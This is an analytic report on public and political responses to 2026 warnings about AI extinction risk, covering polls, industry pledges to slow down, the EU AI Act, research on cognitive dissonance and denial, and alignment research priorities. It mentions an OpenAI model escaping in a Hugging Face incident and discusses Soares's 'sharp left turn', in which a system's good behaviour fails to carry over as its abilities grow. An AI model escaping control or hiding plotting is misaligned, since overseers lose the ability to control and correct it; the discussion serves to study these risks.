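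Anthropic's chief executive joined in on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. In January he had called humanity's passage through powerful AI inevitable. He now said the events of the last few months had convinced him that more caution was necessary, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. He still expected progress to "seem fast" after a slowdown, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any company had slowed down.

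*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly approved of the direction too. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei was sincere but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of its competitors, and the leading company loses less than its rivals if they all agree to slow down.

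President Trump still opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), when a reporter asked him on September 11 whether extinction concerned him, he said that it didn't and that he worried about failing to "win AI". Soon afterwards he called fears of extinction a hoax.

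Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced models, with penalties based on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. But they had announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted it.

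Something similar is true of Amodei's essay. He published it four days after Coxon's post, but more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including one of his co-founders, had signed the July statement. The pressure on him may have come more from inside the industry than from the public. Olson's reasoning helps explain why. One voter among 340 million can hardly affect what Anthropic does, but one of a few hundred researchers whom the company would struggle to replace can affect it a good deal. If the pressure did come mainly from inside, frank warning can produce results without a mass movement, although the researchers would have to keep up the pressure after the company has sold its shares and their own are worth much more.

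### Which polls show a change

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times that autumn, but only the questions they had asked before can show whether fear surged.

Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 percentage points from April 2025. In late September, after the warnings, the Quinnipiac University Poll put the figure at 53 percent. Most of the change therefore came before September, with no further rise visible after the warnings.

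Answers to other repeated survey questions also show that the public was turning against AI before Coxon said anything. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

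These questions aren't about extinction, though. Someone could come to fear that AI will kill everybody in ten years and still expect it to be useful in the meantime. YouGov (2023) asked a much more relevant question in April 2023, when it surveyed 20,810 Americans on how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November 2023, the figure was 43 percent.

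Between those two polls, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It was one of the most prominent warnings yet, but nearly six months later the public was no more concerned than in April. The comparison is imperfect because the April poll came soon after the open letter asking for a pause, which may already have raised concern. Still, it suggests that a series of warnings can leave people no more worried than before.

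YouGov reported that concern rose again after March 2025, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared answers to the same question from 2023 and September 2026. A rise over three years could have many causes, so this comparison can't show how much the September warnings contributed. Measuring that would have required asking the question at the end of August and again a few weeks later.

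Comparing polls that asked different questions can produce almost any trend. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Comparing these two results would suggest that nothing had changed in three years, while comparing YouGov's 46 percent with Quinnipiac's 73 percent would suggest that concern had risen sharply.

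Poll results depend heavily on how strong a belief the question asks about. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call that a moderate risk and say they were somewhat concerned, but they wouldn't call extinction likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from early that summer in which 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. That result is compatible with the 63 and 73 percent.

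Poll results also depend on the options respondents are given. Politico's poll found 48 percent in favour of pausing AI development and 31 percent in favour of continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first poll, and an AI company could accurately quote the others. On this evidence, Amodei's proposal is closer to what most people want than the Sanders and Casar bill.

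Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves, the danger that worries Coxon. A law against misuse might satisfy many of those who tell pollsters that AI threatens human survival.

### Concern without priority

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters reveals more about salience than any of the September polls, because the same people answered questions about extinction and about their priorities. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

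Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a top issue. If 27 percent of voters think extinction is likely and 25 percent think so without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2 percent both expect extinction and rank AI that highly. That is about 7 percent of the voters who expect extinction, compared with about 5 percent of those who don't (4 of the remaining 73).

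One explanation is that many people who tick "likely" don't believe it strongly enough to act on it. Another is that neither party gives them a reason to vote on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, interviewed between September 24 and 28, in which 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither party would do a good job. A voter who is terrified of AI but sees no difference between the parties on the issue has good reason to vote on the cost of living instead.

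Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, expects opinion to move quickly once people feel AI's effects. He compares it to abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that ending the national right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis could make AI a priority in the same way. Voters could respond to the abortion ruling at the next election, but they may not get another chance if the crisis is an AI system that people can no longer control.

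### Whether nothing happened

On October 12, about a month after the warnings, SmarterArticles concluded that "nothing happened." This is understandable, since there was no large march, no general boycott of chatbots and no sign of voters who cared only about AI.

But some of the evidence is from the wrong months to show how people reacted to the September warnings. SmarterArticles points out that AI wasn't among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey and that an AI protest in London drew about 300 people, but the survey was in March and the protest was in February. AI was also missing from the survey because Gallup didn't include it in the list of worries people were asked to rate. SmarterArticles also says belief in the danger rose "on cue", but it relies on a Politico poll with no earlier poll for comparison.

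Better evidence comes from later protests. The Dreamforce rally in San Francisco drew about two dozen people that September, and the London march in November drew hundreds. Both were tiny compared with the 1982 antinuclear rally in Central Park. Petitions against AI have also been far smaller. More than 2 million Americans had signed petitions for a nuclear freeze by June 1982, while the Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence, which anyone in the world can sign online, took a few months to pass 100,000 signatures.

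Still, three months is not long. The freeze campaign took about two years to grow from Forsberg's appeal to the rally in New York. Crowds can gather faster when organisations already exist. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington within six weeks. By then, activists had spent years organising against nuclear power and had local groups that could hire buses. The groups that campaign against superintelligence are much smaller and newer, so the lack of a big march may be due more to weak organisation than to a lack of fear.

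Politicians and companies did respond. Within days, the heads of competing companies said publicly that they favoured a slower pace. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for Congress to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including compulsory safeguards and testing. Such statements are easy to make. In November Anthropic released new models, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The release doesn't prove that the company broke its word, because Amodei had proposed slowing improvement, not halting it. But the public can't check whether the company slowed down without a measure of how fast it would have moved otherwise.

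The November elections are the best place to look for pressure from voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But the candidates talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. Like the data-centre disputes, this supports the view that harms people can picture are easier to campaign on. WilmerHale still expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

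The newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Some of that may be luck or skill at picking likely winners, since a group that mostly backed Democrats would have looked successful that year whatever voters thought of AI.

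Even so, the result could change how legislators behave. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that politicians pay attention to "latent" opinion, meaning what voters would think and do if somebody stirred them up. A senator who reads that 86 percent of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, may support a bill without receiving a single letter, because she worries about the advertisement her next opponent could run. If politicians respond this way, public concern can have effects that protest attendance doesn't show. The industry's poor results would also matter, because they give legislators less reason to fear its money more than they fear voters.

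Political change followed the September warnings, although ordinary people did little that anyone can count. The warnings probably influenced politicians, journalists and the industry more than they influenced the average voter. It is much harder to say how much of the political change they caused, because the cost of living and the war with Iran also mattered in the elections, and the public had been getting more hostile to AI for at least a year. No federal ban or compulsory slowdown had passed by early December. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

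### Fear along party lines

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which means persuading many Republicans. The polls are mixed on how hard that will be. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

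This division seems fairly new. In late 2024, a Rutgers University survey found that 56 percent of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. The surveys asked different questions, so we can't measure the change exactly, but Democrats appear to have gone from the more trusting party to the more worried one. A Republican president's friendship with the industry may have contributed.

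Trump's dismissal of the danger is also a prominent case of reassurance. Two weeks after he dismissed the fears, more than half of Republicans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. He evidently hadn't calmed everyone in his party, but he may have calmed some. Nobody knows how Republicans would have answered if he had agreed with Amodei.

If Democrats adopt AI safety as their cause, worried voters will have a party to support, which could turn some of their concern into votes. But Republicans may start to reject the same policies because Democrats want them, as many did with climate change. The freeze campaign faced this problem. It began with votes in towns that supported Reagan and ended up in the platform of the Democrats, who lost 49 states to him. Campaigners who want a law during Trump's presidency would be wise not to alienate the 54 percent of Republicans who already think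 AI is moving too fast.

### A binding law without mass alarm

The European Union passed a binding law on AI even though no mass movement had demanded it and extinction was not a major issue in any European election. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A code of practice published in 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes loss of control among the risks they should address.

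European officials made a lot of progress regulating AI without needing a frightened public. They used the ordinary methods of product safety law, which they had already applied to toys and lifts. This counts against the claim that governments won't act on AI unless they come under political pressure, which is a premise in the case for telling people plainly how bad the danger could be.

But the Act is weaker evidence against the need for frank warning. The Commission's original proposal said almost nothing about general-purpose models. Legislators worked out most of the rules for them in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made such models famous, and the final negotiations came after the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding rules with self-regulation. Expert warnings may have helped to defeat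 that attempt, even though the public wasn't alarmed. To find out, a historian would have to ask the negotiators, and they may not know what changed their minds.

Europe also gave up fairly little by passing the Act. Most of the companies with the largest models are American, so European governments could regulate them without risking much of their own industry. France and Germany fought hardest over the rules that might hurt their own young AI companies. Under the Act, companies can keep building more powerful systems if they assess the risks, report incidents and satisfy regulators. A treaty to halt the race, by contrast, would require the United States and China to give up something they both badly want.

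The AI Act therefore shows that a government can pass a binding AI law without mass alarm. It doesn't show whether a government would ban superintelligence without it, and no country has yet tested this. If a law needs more public pressure the more it demands, then safety tests and incident reports may require little more than competent officials and some worried experts, while a halt may require a campaign at least as large as the freeze campaign.

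A law without a movement behind it may also be easier to postpone. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The EU did not postpone the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. If companies ask to postpone those too, European legislators will have to judge whether enough voters would notice.

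## How people fear AI and go on using or building it

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, and many of them presumably still use it. Some of the people who build AI seem more frightened than the public but keep working on it, as Evan Hubinger does at Anthropic and Jacob Coxon did until he resigned.

Campaigners often explain this as cognitive dissonance or denial. PauseAI mentions both, along with compartmentalisation, which means keeping a belief apart from the rest of one's life. These are different explanations, and some have better evidence than others. There are also simpler explanations, in which people know what they believe and have reasons for carrying on.

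### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to relieve this discomfort, often by changing whatever is easiest to change. An engineer who thinks her work on AI is dangerous could resign, but it would be easier to decide that the work isn't so dangerous.

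In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested this on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 (roughly $11 or $220 today) to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what each man had been paid asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5.

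Men who hadn't lied rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those paid $20 to lie rated them −0.05, practically the same, but those paid $1 rated them 1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so the lie didn't bother those men much, but that $1 wasn't, so the others made themselves feel better by deciding that the hour had been fairly enjoyable.

In one version of cognitive dissonance theory, discomfort depends on the ratio *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of the thoughts that conflict with what a person did and *C* is the weight of those that support it. Suppose an engineer's fear of AI has a weight of 6. If her only reason to stay is that she likes her colleagues, with a weight of 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If she also owns shares worth millions, with a weight of 16, the ratio falls to 6/24, or 0.25. The theory therefore seems to predict that a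 rich engineer can go on believing that her work might kill everyone more easily than a volunteer doing the same work unpaid. That would fit the fact that some employees of wealthy laboratories talk openly about extinction. But nobody knows how to measure either weight, and the shares might add to *D* instead if the engineer hates to think that she would risk lives for money.

The experiment was also small, with 20 men in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith left out six others who had refused the money, told the waiting student the truth, or planned to tell her later. Men like these were probably the least likely to convince themselves that the peg task was enjoyable.

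### What happened when 39 laboratories tried again

Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid, since someone who could have refused has less of an excuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this version with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group wrote about something else.

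Students who felt free to refuse ended up almost exactly as favourable to higher fees as students who were told to begin (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations), although dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free should have warmed to them most. The students who felt free to refuse were still 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else. Dissonance could explain that, but thinking up arguments may also have persuaded them.

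Defenders of the theory pointed out that the students who had less choice still felt moderately free. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data and found that writing for higher fees changed the views only of students who said they had felt free to refuse. But Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that students with strong views may have felt less free and also been harder to persuade. Although they don't think they disproved the theory, they think their result casts doubt on this kind of experiment, which most earlier researchers had run with fewer than 25 people per group.

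Sleegers and colleagues also worry that the theory is too flexible to refute, because a person can ease dissonance in many ways, such as by treating the conflict as trivial. After a 2025 *New Yorker* article questioned the theory, the psychologist Harmon-Jones wrote that its author had avoided inconvenient information, as the theory predicts. PauseAI's account is similarly flexible. The group says people call AI warnings a cult or a marketing trick because those explanations are comforting. Some people may well dismiss the warnings for comfort, but someone who had calmly examined them and found them wrong might say the same things.

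### Three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how people avoid facing atrocities, distinguished three forms of denial. Carbon Independent's *Climate denial* applies these forms to climate change, and one can also apply them to the OpenAI model's escape in the Hugging Face incident.

- Literal denial rejects the facts. Someone might say that the model never escaped and that OpenAI made up the story for publicity.
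- Interpretive denial accepts the facts but distorts what they mean. Someone might admit that the model got out but call it an ordinary software fault, which tells us nothing about whether people can control AI.
- Implicatory denial accepts the facts and their meaning but ignores what they imply for one's conduct. Someone might agree that the escape was a serious warning, then never mention it again or ask a candidate about it.

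People who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity and then do nothing can't be in literal denial about the danger. If they are in denial at all, it is probably implicatory denial, which means accepting that the danger exists but avoiding its implications.

Cohen's scheme is harder to apply to AI than to the massacres and torture he wrote about, which had already happened. People still disagree about what the Hugging Face incident means. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of early failures may be right. They are in denial only if they suspect that this incident was worse and won't admit it to themselves.

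Implicatory denial also requires a belief with fairly clear implications for what to do. Someone who hears a neighbour being beaten should call the police, but it is much less obvious what an ordinary person should do about superintelligence.

### The town that changed the subject

The best evidence of implicatory denial comes from the sociologist Kari Norgaard, who spent a year in a rural Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby. About 14,000 people lived there, according to Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway*. Snow came late that winter, and residents readily linked the strange weather to global warming. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard describes them as informed and concerned but uncomfortable with the issue. She quotes the remark, "We live in one way, and we think in another."

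Norgaard found that climate change hardly came up in local politics or everyday conversation. She thinks it made people feel guilty about their comfortable lives, afraid of the future and helpless, and that they controlled these feelings partly by limiting how much they heard about it. Eugene Weekly's *Sociologist Asks Why we Ignore Climate Chaos* (2015) gives a short account. People also avoided the subject together, and when everyone helps to change the subject, nobody has to deny anything.

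Norgaard's study is better evidence of denial than a poll, because she talked with people about their feelings and watched what they avoided, rather than inferring denial only from their inaction. Norway was also a good place to study, because organised campaigns to mislead people about the climate had less reach there than in the United States. Still, she studied one town, and its residents had other reasons to do little. Norway produces about a thousandth of the world's emissions, so they may have been right to feel helpless. The country also depends partly on income from oil.

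Something similar may happen when a dinner guest brings up extinction from AI and somebody jokes about robot butlers. A sociologist could look for this by recording what people do when the subject comes up and asking them about it afterwards. But Norgaard's account doesn't fit Anthropic very well. At least some of its staff discuss extinction in public and go on building AI, so silence isn't what keeps them at work.

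### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. One man who had helped with mass cremations recalled handling the bodies like freight. He had felt almost nothing, and his businesslike manner later horrified him. Lifton called this loss of feeling psychic numbing. He thought it protected people from more horror than they could bear, and he later applied the idea to people living with the threat of nuclear war.

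Applying this to AI is a big step, because the man in Hiroshima stopped feeling after he had seen thousands of dead, and AI has not put its users through anything comparable. Someone who reads about extinction without emotion may be numb, or may never have been frightened. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to repeatedly ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how afraid they feel. If their fear faded while their estimates stayed the same, that would suggest numbing, although they might just have gotten used to the idea.

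The activist Joanna Macy described people who led a kind of double life during the Cold War, going about their routines while privately dreading the future. They had nobody to talk to about their fear. A more vivid warning might get through to someone who is numb, but a friend who admitted to being frightened too would probably help these people more.

### What 13 people in Switzerland said about AI

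In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) looked directly for denial by interviewing 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each person rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10, then rated them again after reading a story about an AI disaster and a third time after seeing a related newspaper headline. The disasters were a blackout, a bank's algorithm that froze poor customers' accounts and a huge leak of personal data.

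The researchers had expected people to deny the risks, but mostly found resignation. Participants knew about the threats to jobs and privacy and thought they could do nothing about them. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" Average agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation was already 8.25 out of 10 before the story, rose to 9.42 after it, and was 9.33 after the headline. Agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33, then rose slightly to 3.67.

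Meier and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it can't support much more than tentative conclusions. They had no comparison group, chose people who were convenient to interview, and used only gloomy stories, none of them about extinction. They didn't measure what anyone did afterwards, and participants could easily have guessed how their answers were expected to change.

The researchers were also quick to find bias. They attribute one participant's preference for human work over AI's to status quo bias, and another's view that AI would mostly help at work to optimism bias. Both people may have been right about their own jobs. The researchers' finding that some people felt resigned is more convincing, because they didn't expect it. It suggests that some people who seem to be in denial have noticed the danger and given up on doing anything about it.

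### How Yoshua Bengio looked the other way

In August 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described his own avoidance in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger. He understood the arguments but had "not fully digested" what they meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

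When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He grew more worried that winter and spring, and signed the letter asking for a pause.

Bengio thinks researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they dismiss the thought that the work could be terribly destructive. In TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared it to being told that you have been building a bomb.

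But his account also contains an explanation other than denial. If human-level AI really had been a century away, leaving the problem for later would have been reasonable, especially as nobody knew what such a system would look like. He changed his mind within months of the evidence changing, faster than one would expect of someone determined not to know. His early search for ChatGPT's mistakes could have been defensive or just what any good scientist does with a new system.

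Unreliable memory makes it harder to decide between these explanations. People who change their minds often find their old views hard to understand, and may remember an honest mistake as a failure of courage. Bengio's notes and emails from 2019 would be better evidence than his recollections. They would suggest avoidance if they showed that he put off reading about AI safety because it upset him, and a mistake about timing if he had read about it and written that the problem was a century off.

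He told TIME in 2024 that humans are "very good at cognitive dissonance", by which he meant holding inconsistent beliefs when that helps them reach their goals or fit into a group. This is almost the opposite of Festinger's idea, in which inconsistency bothers people until they do something about it.

### "Better us than others"

Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI laboratories signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so they can hardly have been avoiding the thought of it. In 2015, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

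Many people who build AI say that somebody will make powerful AI anyway, so careful people should get there first. In a 2015 email later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that year. Several OpenAI employees later left to start Anthropic, which says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

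People can fear AI and build it without contradicting themselves. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if they close the company and 15 percent if they keep it open. They can be terrified of AI and still believe that building it makes everyone safer. But if their estimate left out how competition from Anthropic makes rivals hurry and cut corners, and that adds 7 points, then the risk with Anthropic open is 22 percent and they should close it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people estimating them would lose their jobs and a great deal of money if they concluded that the company should close.

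Every AI company can tell itself that it is more careful than all the others, but at most one of them can be right. This argument has already helped take the field from one feared leader, Google, to at least three competing companies.

An outsider has some ways to tell a builder who sincerely believes this from one who is in denial. The sincere builder should want strict rules for every company, because they would remove the main reason to race. She should also be able to say in advance what would make her leave, such as her company falling behind its rivals on safety, and then leave if it happens. A builder in denial would be more likely to avoid evidence about the danger, or to find a new reason for staying whenever someone refuted the old one.

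The evidence from builders' actions so far is mixed. The July statement by employees of AI companies fits the sincere version. AI companies' lobbying against the mild SB 1047 fits it less well, although a company can oppose a badly written bill in good faith. Bengio told TIME that making AI more capable is acceptable if safety keeps up, but that in his opinion this wasn't happening at the leading companies. An employee who agrees with him therefore needs some other reason to stay.

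Some builders admit to other motives. Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for continuing his research, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. After leaving Google in 2023, he said he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Someone who knows he is making an excuse isn't fully deceiving himself. He may want to avoid the danger and also want to do the work.

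### Users who know that quitting changes nothing

A user has an even simpler justification for continuing to use AI. If she cancels a $20 monthly subscription, the company loses $240 a year, which is one part in 100 million of an annual revenue of $24 billion. She can see that her subscription won't decide whether humanity survives without denying any of the risk, which is the collective action problem again.

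Her behaviour may be consistent. She probably fears a future system that nobody can control. She can want governments to ban that system and still use today's chatbot to fix her spreadsheet, just as many people drive to work but vote for cleaner transport.

In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, a couple near Melbourne plan their garden even though they know that approaching fallout from a nuclear war will kill them within months. Nothing they do can stop it, so gardening is about as sensible as anything else. AI users are in a different position, because laws and treaties could still make a difference. But most of what any one user does in an afternoon won't make much difference, so spending it on ordinary things is poor evidence that they are in denial about the risks of AI.

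A better test would offer users a restriction that applies to everybody, such as a law that made all chatbots more expensive and slower to improve. Someone who keeps her subscription only because quitting alone is pointless should support such a law if she thinks it would work, even though she would pay more. Someone in denial would be more likely to avoid the question or look for reasons the law wasn't needed. Polls in which most Americans support regulation fit the first description, as do Meier and colleagues' resigned participants, but people can support a law in a survey without having to pay the higher price.

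### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

Perhaps many people who say that AI threatens humanity don't believe it firmly enough for using or building it to be much of a contradiction. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many switched sides from one interview to the next, in a pattern that looked almost random. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered to be helpful.

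An answer about AI and extinction could express a mood. Someone who is fed up with technology companies may say "very concerned" to show her dislike of them. The small link between expecting extinction and naming AI as a top issue fits this explanation. It also fits that Meier and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of how good AI is for humanity by more than a point after reading one made-up story.

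Smokers know that cigarettes kill and smoke anyway, so it seems that people can know about a danger without acting on it. Cohen began his book on denial with a saying of the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, that to know and not to act is not to know. Taken literally, that seems too strong. It would leave almost nothing for implicatory denial to explain, because people who don't act wouldn't really have the belief.

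A pollster could distinguish a mood from denial by asking the same people the same question three times over several months, with slightly different wording, and offering them an article on the subject. People expressing a mood should give answers that vary, and should be about as willing as anyone else to read the article, because they have no particular wish to avoid it. People in denial should keep saying that the danger is serious but turn down the article or seem uncomfortable reading it. The pollsters who found widespread fear of extinction in 2026 questioned people only once, so their results don't distinguish the two groups.

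### Pointing out the contradiction

People who are shown a conflict between what they believe and what they do might act on the belief, but they could also resolve the conflict by changing the belief, as the men who lied for a dollar seem to have done.

Other experiments have led people to act. In 1992, during a drought in California, Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues approached women leaving a university swimming pool. They asked some of the women to sign a poster urging others to take shorter showers, and asked the same women about their own water use, which reminded them that they sometimes wasted it. These women then showered for less than four minutes on average, compared with about five for women the researchers hadn't approached. Only signing the poster or only answering the questions didn't reliably shorten showers. Each group had only 20 women, so this result deserves some of the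 same suspicion as other small dissonance experiments.

In 1998, Carrie Fried found that people's reactions to their own lapses may depend on who else knows about them. Students whose lapses in recycling stayed anonymous were more willing to support recycling afterwards, while those whose lapses were publicly linked to them tended to decide that recycling was less important. If this applies to AI, shaming an engineer on social media may convince her that the danger is exaggerated. PauseAI's advice to be sympathetic towards people who seem to be in denial would then be practical as well as considerate.

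Festinger's most famous story about a failed belief is also in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he and two colleagues described a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world and flying saucers to rescue its members. They wrote that when nothing happened, the group believed more strongly and began looking for converts. But Kelly concludes in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. So people who discover they were wrong about the end of the world may simply change their minds.

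Bengio's case is more encouraging for people who want builders to act. Futurism's *Final Destination* reports that he changed his work after he faced the conflict between it and his values, and later founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safe AI. But he was a famous professor who could choose a new research topic and keep his post. A 28-year-old engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares would give up much more by changing course, and so might find it easier to believe that the risk is only 2 percent.

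None of these experiments was about AI, and Meier and colleagues made their participants think about AI disasters without confronting them with their own use of AI. A researcher could adapt the shower experiment by asking worried chatbot users to record a short appeal for stricter laws, then privately list what they themselves had done about the danger. Afterwards, the researcher would need to measure both whether participants called a legislator and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A fall in their estimates wouldn't always be an excuse, because some would have thought seriously about the probability for the first time.

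The effect would also depend on which contradiction the researcher pointed out. Someone who feels like a hypocrite for wasting water can relieve that feeling by taking shorter showers, which save water, but a chatbot user can relieve it by cancelling her subscription without taking any public action.

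## Whether experts work on the hardest problems when told the outlook is bad

At most a few thousand people do full-time research on keeping advanced AI under control, so what they choose to work on may matter more than how many voters protest. Some of the most pessimistic researchers think their colleagues are too hopeful, and that this leads them to pick problems they can make progress on instead of the decisive ones. Others think that researchers join the field because progress looks possible, and that despair drives them away.

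Both sides are mostly arguing about alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.

### The problem Soares says researchers avoid

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asked whether each of about a dozen research plans dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn". Suppose a system is trained to behave well on every task its developers give it, then becomes able to reason about things far outside its training. Soares expects its abilities to carry over to the new situations, but not its good behaviour. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people desires that led them to have children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control.

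One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that this would help only if the truthfulness survived the turn, and that nobody knew how to make any goal survive it. He thought researchers couldn't even build a powerful AI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible, and diamond is much easier to define than truth. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares expected this plan to fail just when the first system began using concepts that were new to the second.

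He was kinder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, though he thought most people doing it were aiming too low. He compared the whole field to pandemic planners who ignore the worst outbreaks and encourage people to eat healthily to strengthen their immune systems. He predicted "death by problem not assailed," though he didn't think the problem was extraordinarily hard.

The essay only partly supports the idea that optimism is to blame. Soares says that some researchers convince themselves alignment is easy because a language model can learn to answer moral questions. But others on his list doubt that the turn will happen, or hope to find a way around it. He also made up most of their side of the conversation, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them.

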